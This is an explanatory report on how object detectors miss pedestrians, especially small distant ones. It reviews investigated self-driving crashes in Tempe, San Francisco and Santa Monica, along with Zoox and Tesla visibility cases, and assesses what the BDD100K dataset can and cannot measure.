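# Measuring pedestrian detection failures in self-driving cars with BDD100K and other driving datasets

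## How a detector finds pedestrians and why it misses small ones

Most self-driving car designs locate pedestrians with an object detector, a trained model that takes in sensor data and outputs boxes around pedestrians, vehicles and other objects. Each box has a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. To measure how often a detector errs, researchers run it on recorded driving images and compare its boxes with those drawn by human annotators, known as the ground truth. BDD100K, from the Berkeley DeepDrive group, is one of the best-known driving datasets, with 100,000 video clips and one frame per clip labelled for object detection. KITTI and CityPersons are older and smaller. Much detector research also uses COCO, a set of everyday photographs covering 80 kinds of object, but results on COCO are only a rough guide to performance on roads.

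Researchers usually condense a detector's results into an average, which can hide poor performance on small objects, the best-documented weakness of detectors. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection*, tested detectors on SODA-D, a driving dataset with many small objects. They measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. Their best model scored 55.0 out of 100 on the dataset's largest size band and 21.4 on its smallest. The gap is similar on COCO, where the smallest version of the detector in *RF-DETR* (2025) scored 70.0 on large objects and 25.2 on small ones.

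### From the camera to the brakes

A self-driving car may capture 30 camera frames a second. Many cars also use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves. The detector turns each camera frame into a list of boxes. A tracker then links boxes that shift slightly from one frame to the next and treats them as one pedestrian with a speed and a direction. From that track, a prediction module estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. The planner selects a path and a speed that avoid those positions, and the controller steers or brakes to follow the plan. The detector's boxes, classes and confidence scores therefore all affect how the car estimates risk, as Roman, Sirjue and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*.

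An error early in this chain affects the later steps. If the detector outputs no box for a pedestrian, the tracker has nothing to link, and the car will not brake unless another sensor detects the pedestrian. Intermittent boxes can also make tracking fail. In *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026), a system using a camera on a bicycle confirmed 308 of 315 overtaking vehicles. Three of the seven failures happened because the detector picked up the vehicle too sporadically or too late for the tracker to form a continuous track. Motor vehicles passing a bicycle fill far more of the image than a pedestrian down the street.

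### How a detector learns and what it outputs

Before training, researchers divide the labelled images into three splits. They train the model on the training split, compare versions of it on the validation split, and calculate a final score on the test split, which they don't use in either earlier step. CityPersons has 2,975 training images, 500 validation images and 1,525 test images.

During training, the model predicts boxes for an image and a loss function turns the mistakes into a single number. An optimisation algorithm then nudges the model's internal weights in the direction that lowers this number, and repeats the process over many thousands of images. The loss has two main parts:

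total loss = classification loss + λ × box loss

The classification loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct class. The box loss grows as the predicted edges move away from the labelled ones, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. Before calculating either loss, the training procedure matches some of the model's many candidate boxes to labelled people. The matched candidates are positives, and the procedure trains the model to output "background" for the rest.

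*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) breaks down how a trained detector processes a new image. First, a network called the backbone converts the pixels into feature maps, which are grids of cells that each hold numbers describing one patch of the image. The detector then lays out candidate boxes. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, RetinaNet starts with 163,206 candidates, while Faster R-CNN, another standard detector, narrows its candidates to 1,000 at an early stage. The detector then adjusts the position of each candidate, scores it for every class, and discards candidates that score below the confidence threshold.

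Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same person, so a last step removes duplicates. The common method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any other box of the same class that overlaps it heavily. Some newer detectors skip this step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to output one box per object. In detectors that still use suppression, the boxes of two pedestrians walking close together may overlap enough for one to eliminate the other. *DensePed-Lite* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where only a pedestrian's head is visible and the detector gives a high score to a poorly placed box, which can then suppress better ones.

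### Counting the errors in one image

To compare detections with the ground truth, researchers need a rule for when a box is close enough. They use intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1 and separate boxes have an IoU of 0. Under the usual rule, which Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) set out in *TIDE*, a detection matches a labelled object if it has the same class and an IoU above a threshold, typically 0.5. Each labelled object can match only one detection. A labelled object without a match is a miss, and a detection without a match is a false alarm. Three ratios follow:

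- precision = matches ÷ (matches + false alarms)
- recall = matches ÷ labelled objects
- miss rate = 1 − recall

Imagine a street scene with five labelled pedestrians, for which a detector outputs these six boxes:

| Confidence | What the box surrounds | IoU | Outcome if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | Adult on the crossing | 0.88 | Match |
| 0.91 | Second adult on the crossing | 0.81 | Match |
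| 0.74 | Woman at the kerb | 0.63 | Match |
| 0.58 | Postbox | 0 | False alarm |
| 0.41 | Man between parked cars | 0.56 | Match |
| 0.34 | Tree trunk | 0 | False alarm |

The detector draws no box around the fifth pedestrian, a child at the far end of the street. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the first four boxes remain, so precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5 and the miss rate is 40%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 restores the box around the man between the cars but also adds a second false alarm. Precision falls to 4/6 and the miss rate falls to 20%, because the detector still misses the child.

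Real detectors can have much higher precision than recall. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a KITTI scene with nine labelled objects, in which the detector matched five and raised no false alarms, giving a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%. One of the four missed objects was a cyclist. Across all of CityPersons, the small detector in *DensePed-Lite* had a precision of 79.7% and a recall of 52.9%, so it missed nearly half of the labelled pedestrians.

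Bolya and colleagues sort misses and false alarms by cause. A box may be in the right place but have the wrong class, or it may have the right class but be poorly placed, which they define as an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. It may also duplicate another box or contain only background. Some pedestrians have no box near them at all. The standard count does not separate all of these errors, because a badly placed box counts as a false alarm and also leaves its pedestrian unmatched. For a self-driving car, a slightly misplaced pedestrian box is a much milder problem than a missing one.

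A detector can also change its classification of the same person from frame to frame. It may classify someone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian in one frame, a cyclist in the next and a pedestrian again in the third. Scoring each frame separately counts two correct classifications and one wrong one, but doesn't record the switching. Because pedestrians and cyclists move differently, a prediction module that relies on the class may revise its forecast each time the class changes. Some trackers will also start a new track and lose the person's earlier motion.

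### Why small figures disappear

A person's height in the image equals the camera's focal length in pixels times the person's real height, divided by their distance from the camera. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre adult 42 metres away appears about 40 pixels tall, and a one-metre child at the same distance appears about 24. COCO counts an object as small if it covers an area of less than 32 by 32 pixels, and many studies follow this convention, according to *Small Object Detection* (Nikouei, Baroutian and colleagues, 2025). Both pedestrians count as small, even though the adult is more than 32 pixels tall, because people are much narrower than they are tall.

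These small pedestrians are also close enough that a car needs to detect them. A car travelling at 100 km/h must detect a pedestrian from at least 50 metres away to brake in time, according to *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a set of thermal-camera driving images. In both thermal datasets the paper compares, more than 35% of the labelled people are 29 pixels tall or smaller.

Most detectors shrink the image before processing it. A BDD100K frame is 1,280 pixels wide and a common input width is 640, so a pedestrian 40 pixels tall and 16 wide shrinks to 20 by 8, which leaves a quarter of the original pixels for detection.

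The backbone reduces the image further. Detectors commonly predict from feature maps whose cells cover 8, 16 and 32 pixels a side. At 8 pixels per cell, a 32-by-32-pixel object covers a 4-by-4 grid, as Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Generalized Small Object Detection*. The 20-by-8 pedestrian is two and a half cells tall and one cell wide. On the 16-pixel map, the same pedestrian is about one cell tall and half a cell wide, and shares that cell with the wall or hedge behind. The detector has to distinguish a person from a signpost using the little information in those cells. A nearby car 200 pixels wide still spans 25 cells on the 8-pixel map and loses little detail.

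Small objects also often receive few or no positive candidates during training. Many detectors in YOLO, a widely used family of fast models, count a grid point as positive only if it lies inside the labelled box. When the points are 8 pixels apart, a box 6 pixels wide can fall between two columns and contain none. Jocher and colleagues point out that such an object contributes nothing to either part of the loss, so the model learns nothing from its label. Other detectors assign positives by overlap with preset boxes, which also puts small objects at a disadvantage because they rarely overlap a preset box by much.

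The same error in pixels reduces overlap more for a small box than for a large one. *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a box of 20 by 20 pixels whose prediction is off by 6 pixels in each direction. The two boxes share 14 × 14 = 196 pixels and together cover 604, so the IoU is 32.5%. For a box of 70 by 70, the same error gives an IoU of 71.8%. Pedestrian boxes are even narrower. If the prediction for the 20-by-8 pedestrian is 3 pixels too far to the left, the IoU is 45% and the prediction counts as both a miss and a false alarm. At that distance, 3 pixels correspond to roughly 25 centimetres, which would hardly change what a car ought to do. Part of the low score for small pedestrians therefore comes from the strictness of the scoring rule, but the score alone doesn't show how large that part is.

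The last mechanism is that easy background can dominate the training loss. Suppose nearly all of RetinaNet's 163,206 candidates are easy background, and the model gives each of them a 99% probability of being background. With the standard loss, −ln(*p*), each one contributes about 0.01, for a total of about 1,640. A small pedestrian that the model gives a 5% probability contributes 3.0. Training can therefore reduce the total loss more by making the model slightly more confident about the background than by improving its recognition of the pedestrian. The same imbalance can arise between classes when cars greatly outnumber people.

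Measurements of where detectors fail fit this account. Miller and colleagues traced the misses of two detectors on COCO and found that, by far, the most common failure was classifying a candidate box around the object as background. This explained roughly 58% of the misses for Faster R-CNN and 78% for RetinaNet. They did not separate the results by object size. The shares also shifted considerably on images from robots, so the exact percentages may not hold for driving data.

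### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to shrink the image less. *RAMS* (Khemani, Leri and colleagues, 2026) measured recall for pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users on KITTI, and found 24.2%, 41.2% and 59.0% at input sizes of 320, 416 and 640 pixels. It also used a larger model at each step, so resolution accounts for only part of the gain. *GTR* (2026) kept the model design fixed and varied only the resolution, though it used COCO, which isn't a driving dataset. Going from 640 to 1,280 pixels a side raised average precision for small objects from 36.4 to 42.4, while the score for large objects stayed at about 70. Computation rose from 34 to 130 billion operations per image, and processing time doubled. Most of the improvement was already present at 1,024 pixels, where average precision for small objects was 42.1 and each image took 84 billion operations.

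There is some evidence that resolution affects driving itself. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies networks that go from camera image to driving commands without a separate detector. Reducing the input to three quarters of its normal scale led to significantly more traffic-light violations, while lane-keeping hardly changed. Traffic lights are smaller in the image than lanes. Distant pedestrians are also small, though the experiment did not isolate their effect.

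A second approach is to use finer feature maps. Most modern detectors already combine coarse maps, which are better at telling classes apart, with finer ones that preserve position. Designers can add still finer maps, as in *TriBand-BEV* (2026), a lidar pedestrian detector whose finest level has half the resolution of its input. But when Wang and colleagues fed the finest backbone map into an existing detector, computation rose from 354 to 3,058 billion operations per image. Their own method samples that map sparsely and needs only 408 billion. On SODA-D, it raised the same detector's score for the smallest objects from 10.5 to 12.6, though most of the gap remained. Operation counts can also understate how much a method slows a detector. On two sets of aerial images, their method added 98 to 208 milliseconds per image to another family of detectors running on an older server processor, and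 a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds.

Cropping avoids the initial shrinking. The software cuts the frame into overlapping tiles, runs the detector on each tile at full resolution and merges the results, so the 40-pixel pedestrian stays 40 pixels tall. Covering a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels with 640-pixel tiles that overlap by half takes six tiles, and so six runs of the detector. To save time, *ROI-Gated SAHI* (Riyadh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tiles only the regions where a quick first pass has found something. On 128 COCO photographs this was slower on average than tiling everything, and accuracy dropped from 0.757 to 0.660, though on one sparse scene it was almost seven times faster. COCO photographs are small to begin with, so this is not a fair test for driving video. But in driving video too, the first pass would work on a copy of the image shrunk to 416 pixels,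 and a pedestrian too small to be detected in that copy may never be included in a tile.

Changes to training add no computation in the car. RetinaNet introduced focal loss, which at its usual setting multiplies each candidate's loss by (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. In the example above, the total for the easy background falls from about 1,640 to 0.16, while the pedestrian's contribution falls only from 3.0 to 2.7. Jocher and colleagues changed the assignment rule in YOLO26 so that even tiny objects always receive positive candidates. Other researchers copy small objects and paste them elsewhere in the training images to get more examples. These methods help a model make better use of the pixels it receives, but they don't restore detail lost when the image was shrunk.

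The processor in the car limits how many small pedestrians the detector can find, and that limit can tighten during a drive. Khemani and colleagues designed their system to switch to a smaller model and a smaller input when the processor is busy. The system avoids the smallest model for half a second after it detects a pedestrian or cyclist, but this safeguard only works if the model already running detects them. Once the smallest model was running, it missed the road user in about 76% of the frames that contained one, and in those frames nothing triggered the switch back.

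## Which perception errors have led to injuries

To test for dangerous errors, researchers need to know which errors have hurt people. The best evidence comes from crash investigations, because investigators can obtain a vehicle's logs and reconstruct what its software calculated from moment to moment. They can ask which stage of the system would have prevented the injury if it had worked correctly. The failure is in perception if the software never detects a person, in prediction if it detects the person but forecasts the wrong path, and in planning if it forecasts the right path but brakes too late. Sometimes a person appears so late that no braking could prevent a collision. A single crash can involve several of these problems, and companies, regulators and outside experts often disagree about which one mattered.

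### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whose class kept changing

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV carrying Uber's experimental driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, street-lit road, away from any crosswalk. The car had a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

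| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Path the software predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
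| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system's radar detected her when she was about 107 metres away, and its software tracked an object at her position until the crash. But the software never classified the object as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross the road.

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already located it, and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally be expected to continue along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions and usually treated it as stationary. Objects classed as "other" also had no goal, and the software ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The woman was walking across the road the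 whole time, but after each change of class the software could not use her earlier positions to predict her path.

Keeping the history might not have been enough. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software consistently classified her as a bicycle, which gave it about a second of new history. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, a goal it had assigned because of the wrong class. Even the right class would have helped only if it had stayed the same, because Uber's software had no crossing goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk and could predict such a crossing only from the measured speed of a person it continuously classified as a pedestrian. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during test drives.

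The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 43 mph (70 km/h). Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to intervene during that second, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely while building up the braking gradually and decelerating at no more than 7 m/s². The collision was unavoidable within those limits, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

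Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the collision. It needed about 27 metres to stop at 7 m/s², even if the brakes had acted instantly. Braking immediately, with the faster build-up of braking force that Uber later allowed, would still have reduced the impact speed to roughly 23 mph. At 2.6 seconds before the collision, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42, even within Uber's original braking limits. A correct forecast at that moment could therefore have prevented the collision, while better emergency braking alone would probably have made it less severe.

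Uber later simulated the collision using its software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and stopped the car in time. By then Uber had made the software keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, added crossing the road as a possible goal for jaywalkers and removed the one-second delay, so the simulation can't show which change mattered most. Volvo simulated its standard emergency braking, which Uber had switched off. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

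The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. The operator said she had been attending to the system's tablet, but investigators found no interaction with it near the time of the crash, and records showed that her phone account was streaming a television show. The probable-cause finding reflects Uber's decision to rely on a person to catch the errors it expected an experimental system to make, and doesn't clear the software.

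An ordinary detection score would not have recorded the system's switching between classes in this encounter. If annotators had labelled the woman as a pedestrian, a score for that class would have counted a miss in every frame, while a score that ignored class would have credited the system with finding her almost throughout. In the car's own video, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Annotators working from camera images alone might have drawn no box before then, in which case a detector that output nothing until that point would have lost no points. The street was considerably brighter than the video suggests. In a re-enactment, a police officer in the same car could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

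### San Francisco, 2023: losing someone after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car up to the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). It attributed the initial impact to the driver who had thrown her into the robotaxi's path. On that account, the first collision happened because she appeared in the robotaxi's path late, and the dragging was a separate failure.

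After the impact, her feet and lower legs remained visible to the robotaxi's left-side camera until its final stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. It also classified the collision as a side impact and responded by pulling over instead of making an emergency stop. The software did not register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, and set off towards the kerb at up to 7.7 mph. Carrier Management (2024) also reports that the software misjudged the woman's location, the part of the car that hit her and the car's own location.

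These were mostly perception errors, if perception includes sensing a collision and knowing which lane the car is in. The planner acted on the information it received, but it lacked a rule to keep the car stopped when a nearby pedestrian disappears from tracking at the moment of a collision. The software had been tracking the pedestrian immediately before the impact and then lost track of her, so such a rule would have protected her without any improvement in detection.

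The public dispute was mainly about disclosure. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, stating in part that the company had not told it about the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise acknowledged this when it released the outside findings. Exponent worked for Cruise, which is a reason for caution about its favourable finding that tracking was accurate before impact.

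Another company, Zoox, later reported a similar weakness in its robotaxis. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, a stopped or barely moving vehicle might in rare cases set off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it. Zoox said a separate system detects impacts and alerts its remote staff. Someone lying against the side of a car may fill much of an image, so detecting them is a very different problem from spotting a small figure down the street.

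### Santa Monica, 2026: a child between stopped cars

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account that draws on video from the car and a school camera, the child got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front. The robotaxi was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. The child reported minor injuries, although police had said that first responders reported none, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026).

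Waymo attributes the crash to the child coming into view late. It wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the child as soon as they began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If this account matches the logs, the detector made no significant error, and its quick response reduced the harm.

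In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects that Waymo's model covers only what happens once the child is visible. A careful driver at school drop-off time would expect children to step out from between cars and would slow down beforehand. On this view, the error was in planning, and a faster reaction does not excuse it.

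A rough calculation from Waymo's figures shows why the approach speed matters. At a constant rate of braking, the distance needed is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds, so the distance in which the robotaxi slowed from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped it completely from about 15.9 mph (17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9). The limit was 15 mph in the adjoining zone, which ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site. A slower car would also have reached the child at a different moment, so the calculation can't show that a lower speed would have prevented the collision. The robotaxi was already 8 mph below the limit at the crash site, but it had recently turned at a junction, so its low speed may not have reflected caution.

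In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the car showed appropriate caution given the time of day, the nearby school and the children present. NHTSA described the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB's later account, published in March 2026, says it was waiting in a queue. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause when it published that account.

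### Smoke, glare and fog

Some perception failures result from poor visibility. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into thick smoke that hid an active fire scene, where nobody had yet set out traffic cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped, and a remote employee backed it out. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox said it was the only event of its kind in the company's history, according to Quartz (2026).

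Zoox reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes, and recalled 105 vehicles to update it. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to self-driving companies that the agency had documented multiple cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes. Smoke can hide firefighters completely, so even a car that detects every visible pedestrian has to recognise the smoke itself as a reason to stop.

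The most serious open inquiry into crashes in poor visibility concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes while a human driver remains responsible. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021. After reports of four crashes, NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which covered about 2.4 million cars. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that typically precedes a recall. The inquiry now covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA has linked nine incidents to the problem and is reviewing six more. In the document that opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA (2026) reports one death and one injury.

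NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's FSD centres on the software that should recognise when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras and warn the driver in time. In several of the crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. These failures are related but need different tests. A detector may fail in fog without causing a crash if the car slows down and alerts the driver early enough. If the software does not register that its view has deteriorated, it can output no bounding box both when the road is empty and when there is a pedestrian the cameras cannot see.

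Tesla's analysis indicated that a later software update, if installed at the time, might have affected three of the nine incidents. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for more records, including material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it doesn't establish that radar would have prevented these crashes. The inquiry still appeared to be open on 5 December 2026, when *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), by the Chinese motoring account 试驾备忘录, described it as continuing. It is therefore unsettled whether the main fault lies with the detector, the warning system or the supervising drivers.

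### What a test would have to measure

Each case points to something that researchers could measure before a crash happens:

| Case and error | Stage at fault | Quantity to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe: class kept changing | Perception and prediction | Class changes per encounter; error in the predicted position one to three seconds ahead |
| Tempe: braking held back | Planning | Time from recognising an emergency to full braking; impact speed |
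| San Francisco: woman lost after impact | Perception | Share of time the system keeps track of a person lying against or under the car |
| San Francisco: wrong impact type and lane | Perception, with a planning rule that made it worse | Share of staged collisions classified correctly; error in the car's own position |
| Santa Monica: child from between cars | Disputed: late appearance or planning | Delay from first visibility to detection and braking; approach speed where people may be hidden |
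| Las Vegas: drove into smoke | Perception and response | Distance at which the car recognises smoke; share of trials in which it stops outside |
| Tesla: glare, fog and dust | Under investigation | Miss rate at each level of visibility; seconds of warning before the driver must act |

Most of these quantities require a sequence of frames, and several require a moving car. BDD100K labels one frame per clip for object detection, which is enough to find a wrong class or a missing box but not to determine how often the class changed during an encounter or whether the car braked in time.

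A handful of investigated crashes also can't show how common each error is. Investigators tend to hear about an error only after it has contributed to a collision or a conspicuous near miss. Uber's test vehicles had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, and nobody has published how often the software changed a pedestrian's class on those drives without consequence. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents across its fleet in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber. Those records cover collisions, so they leave out misclassified pedestrians whom the car did not hit. To estimate the risk from a particular error, researchers would need to know how many encounters involved it and how many of those ended in injury.

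Failing to detect small, distant pedestrians could still be dangerous, even though none of the detailed reconstructions identifies it as the cause. The Uber car had lidar and radar to find a pedestrian whom its cameras barely recorded, and the Waymo was moving slowly when the child, hidden until the last moment, appeared. A car that relies on cameras at 60 mph on an unlit road could fail in ways that these two cases don't show.

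## What BDD100K contains and what it leaves out

*BDD100K*, the 2020 paper by Yu, Chen and colleagues that presents the dataset, describes 100,000 clips from more than 50,000 rides in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other populous parts of the United States. Tens of thousands of ordinary drivers recorded the footage with phones and uploaded it through Nexar, a dashcam company. About 40% of the labelled images show night scenes, which researchers need in large numbers to find failures on dark roads.

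Each BDD100K clip lasts 40 seconds at 30 frames a second, with a resolution of 1,280 by 720 pixels. Annotators drew detection boxes on only one of its roughly 1,200 frames, at the tenth second. That time is fixed whether or not anything dangerous is happening, so most of the labelled images show routine driving. They are useful for estimating how often a detector errs on an ordinary trip, but they contain few near misses, which is why other researchers build datasets from rare events.

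In Vis4D, a software library that can load the dataset, the ten classes are called pedestrian, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic light and traffic sign. Each box also has a flag for occlusion (something hides part of the object) and a flag for truncation (the edge of the image cuts the object off). Annotators marked 47% of the 1.84 million boxes as occluded and 7% as truncated. Both flags are yes or no, so a pedestrian partly hidden by a lamp post gets the same mark as a child whose head barely shows above a parked car.

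Yu and colleagues put 70,000 clips in the training split, 10,000 in the validation split and 20,000 in the test split. The test images come without labels, according to *Neural Network Generalization* (2019), a study of how camera parameters affect detectors. An outside evaluator who wants to inspect individual misses on images not used for training therefore has the 10,000 validation images, which contain roughly 12,000 pedestrians if pedestrians are as common there as in the training split. A new split should keep clips from the same ride together, because otherwise the detector may be trained and tested on images of the same street taken a few minutes apart.

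Annotators also tagged each image by weather, scene and time of day. The supplement to *BDD100K* lists 52,511 daytime images, 39,986 at night and 7,285 at dawn or dusk. City streets account for 61,960 images, highways for 24,987 and residential areas for 11,753. An evaluator can use these tags to score a detector separately on, say, rainy city streets at night, but some conditions are almost absent. Only 181 images are tagged as foggy, compared with 53,525 tagged as clear. If fog is equally common in every split, the validation split has about 18 foggy images with about 22 pedestrians in total, far too few to compare detectors. The night tag covers both brightly lit avenues and unlit roads.

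For 2,000 of the clips, annotators followed objects through the whole 40 seconds and drew boxes on five frames a second. The training and validation parts of this tracking set contain about 24,000 pedestrians and 440,000 pedestrian boxes, an average of 3.7 seconds per pedestrian. An evaluator can use these boxes to count how often a detector changes a pedestrian's class during an encounter, as Uber's software did in Tempe, but a change that lasts less than a fifth of a second may fall between two labelled frames.

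### More pedestrians, but fewer in each image

BDD100K has far more labelled pedestrians than the older datasets in the supplement's comparison:

| Dataset | People in the training split | People per image |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech Pedestrians | 1,273 | 1.4 |
| KITTI | 6,336 | 0.8 |
| CityPersons | 19,654 | 7.0 |
| BDD100K | 86,047 | 1.2 |

CityPersons adds pedestrian labels to Cityscapes, a set of street images from Germany and neighbouring countries. BDD100K has more than four times as many people in total, but only about a sixth as many per image on average, because many of its images show highways and other places with little foot traffic.

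CityPersons has many more overlapping pedestrians per image, so it is better for testing detection in crowds, where people hide one another and a detector's duplicate-removal step may delete a correct box. BDD100K is more useful for testing a detector across different streets, weather and light. It also has many images without pedestrians, which help measure false alarms.

The total of 86,047 also doesn't show how many pedestrians appear in the conditions that matter most. Pedestrians on fast roads at night are probably scarce, since highways have few pedestrians at any hour. An evaluator should count them by combining the tags with the boxes before relying on a score for those conditions. Across the whole dataset, annotators labelled only 6,461 cyclists and motorcyclists, compared with 129,262 pedestrians and more than a million cars.

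### Training by day and testing by night

Yu and colleagues tested how much the variety of images matters. They trained Faster R-CNN on 30,000 daytime images, then trained it separately on 30,000 images from other times of day and on 30,000 random images. They scored each version with mean average precision (mAP), which averages the detector's accuracy over the classes. The supplement also gives scores for small objects:

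| Training images | Daytime test, all objects | Daytime test, small objects | Non-daytime test, all objects | Non-daytime test, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 16.4 | 23.6 | 10.5 |
| Non-daytime | 25.9 | 12.8 | 25.3 | 11.6 |
| Random mix | 29.5 | 15.7 | 26.0 | 12.8 |

The detector trained on daytime images lost 7.0 points when tested on non-daytime images. Training on non-daytime images recovered only 1.7 of those points. The other 5.3 points remain when each detector is tested in the condition it was trained on, so most of the drop is not caused by a mismatch between training and test conditions, although Yu and colleagues interpret the drop as a large mismatch. Darkness hides detail, and the two sets may also contain different numbers and sizes of objects. Annotators may have drawn less accurate boxes on dark images.

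The random mix gives better evidence that diverse training images help. Slightly under half of its images were taken outside daytime, yet the detector trained on it scored higher on non-daytime images than the detector trained on 30,000 of them, by 0.7 points for all objects and 1.2 points for small ones. On daytime images it scored only 1.1 points lower than the detector trained on daytime images alone, a worthwhile sacrifice for a car that has to drive at all hours.

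A parallel experiment compared city streets with other scenes. The detector trained on city streets scored 29.5 on city images and 26.5 on the rest. The detector trained on non-city images scored 24.9 and 24.3, so it did worse than the city-trained detector even on non-city images. The city-trained detector probably had more objects to learn from, because Yu and colleagues kept the number of images equal but not the number of boxes. A mismatch between training and test scenes can't explain its higher score on non-city images.

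Neither experiment measures pedestrian detection separately. The scores average over ten classes, including trains, which have only 179 boxes in the whole dataset. A fall of 7.0 points could mean that pedestrian detection fell by 20 points and the other classes by an average of about 5.6, or that pedestrian detection did not fall at all and the others fell by an average of about 7.8. The experiments tested only one type of detector, on images from one country and one collection system. They are good evidence that a detector should be trained on mixed conditions, but they can't show that BDD100K is varied enough for a detector to work in a new country or with a new camera.

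### What an evaluator cannot measure with BDD100K

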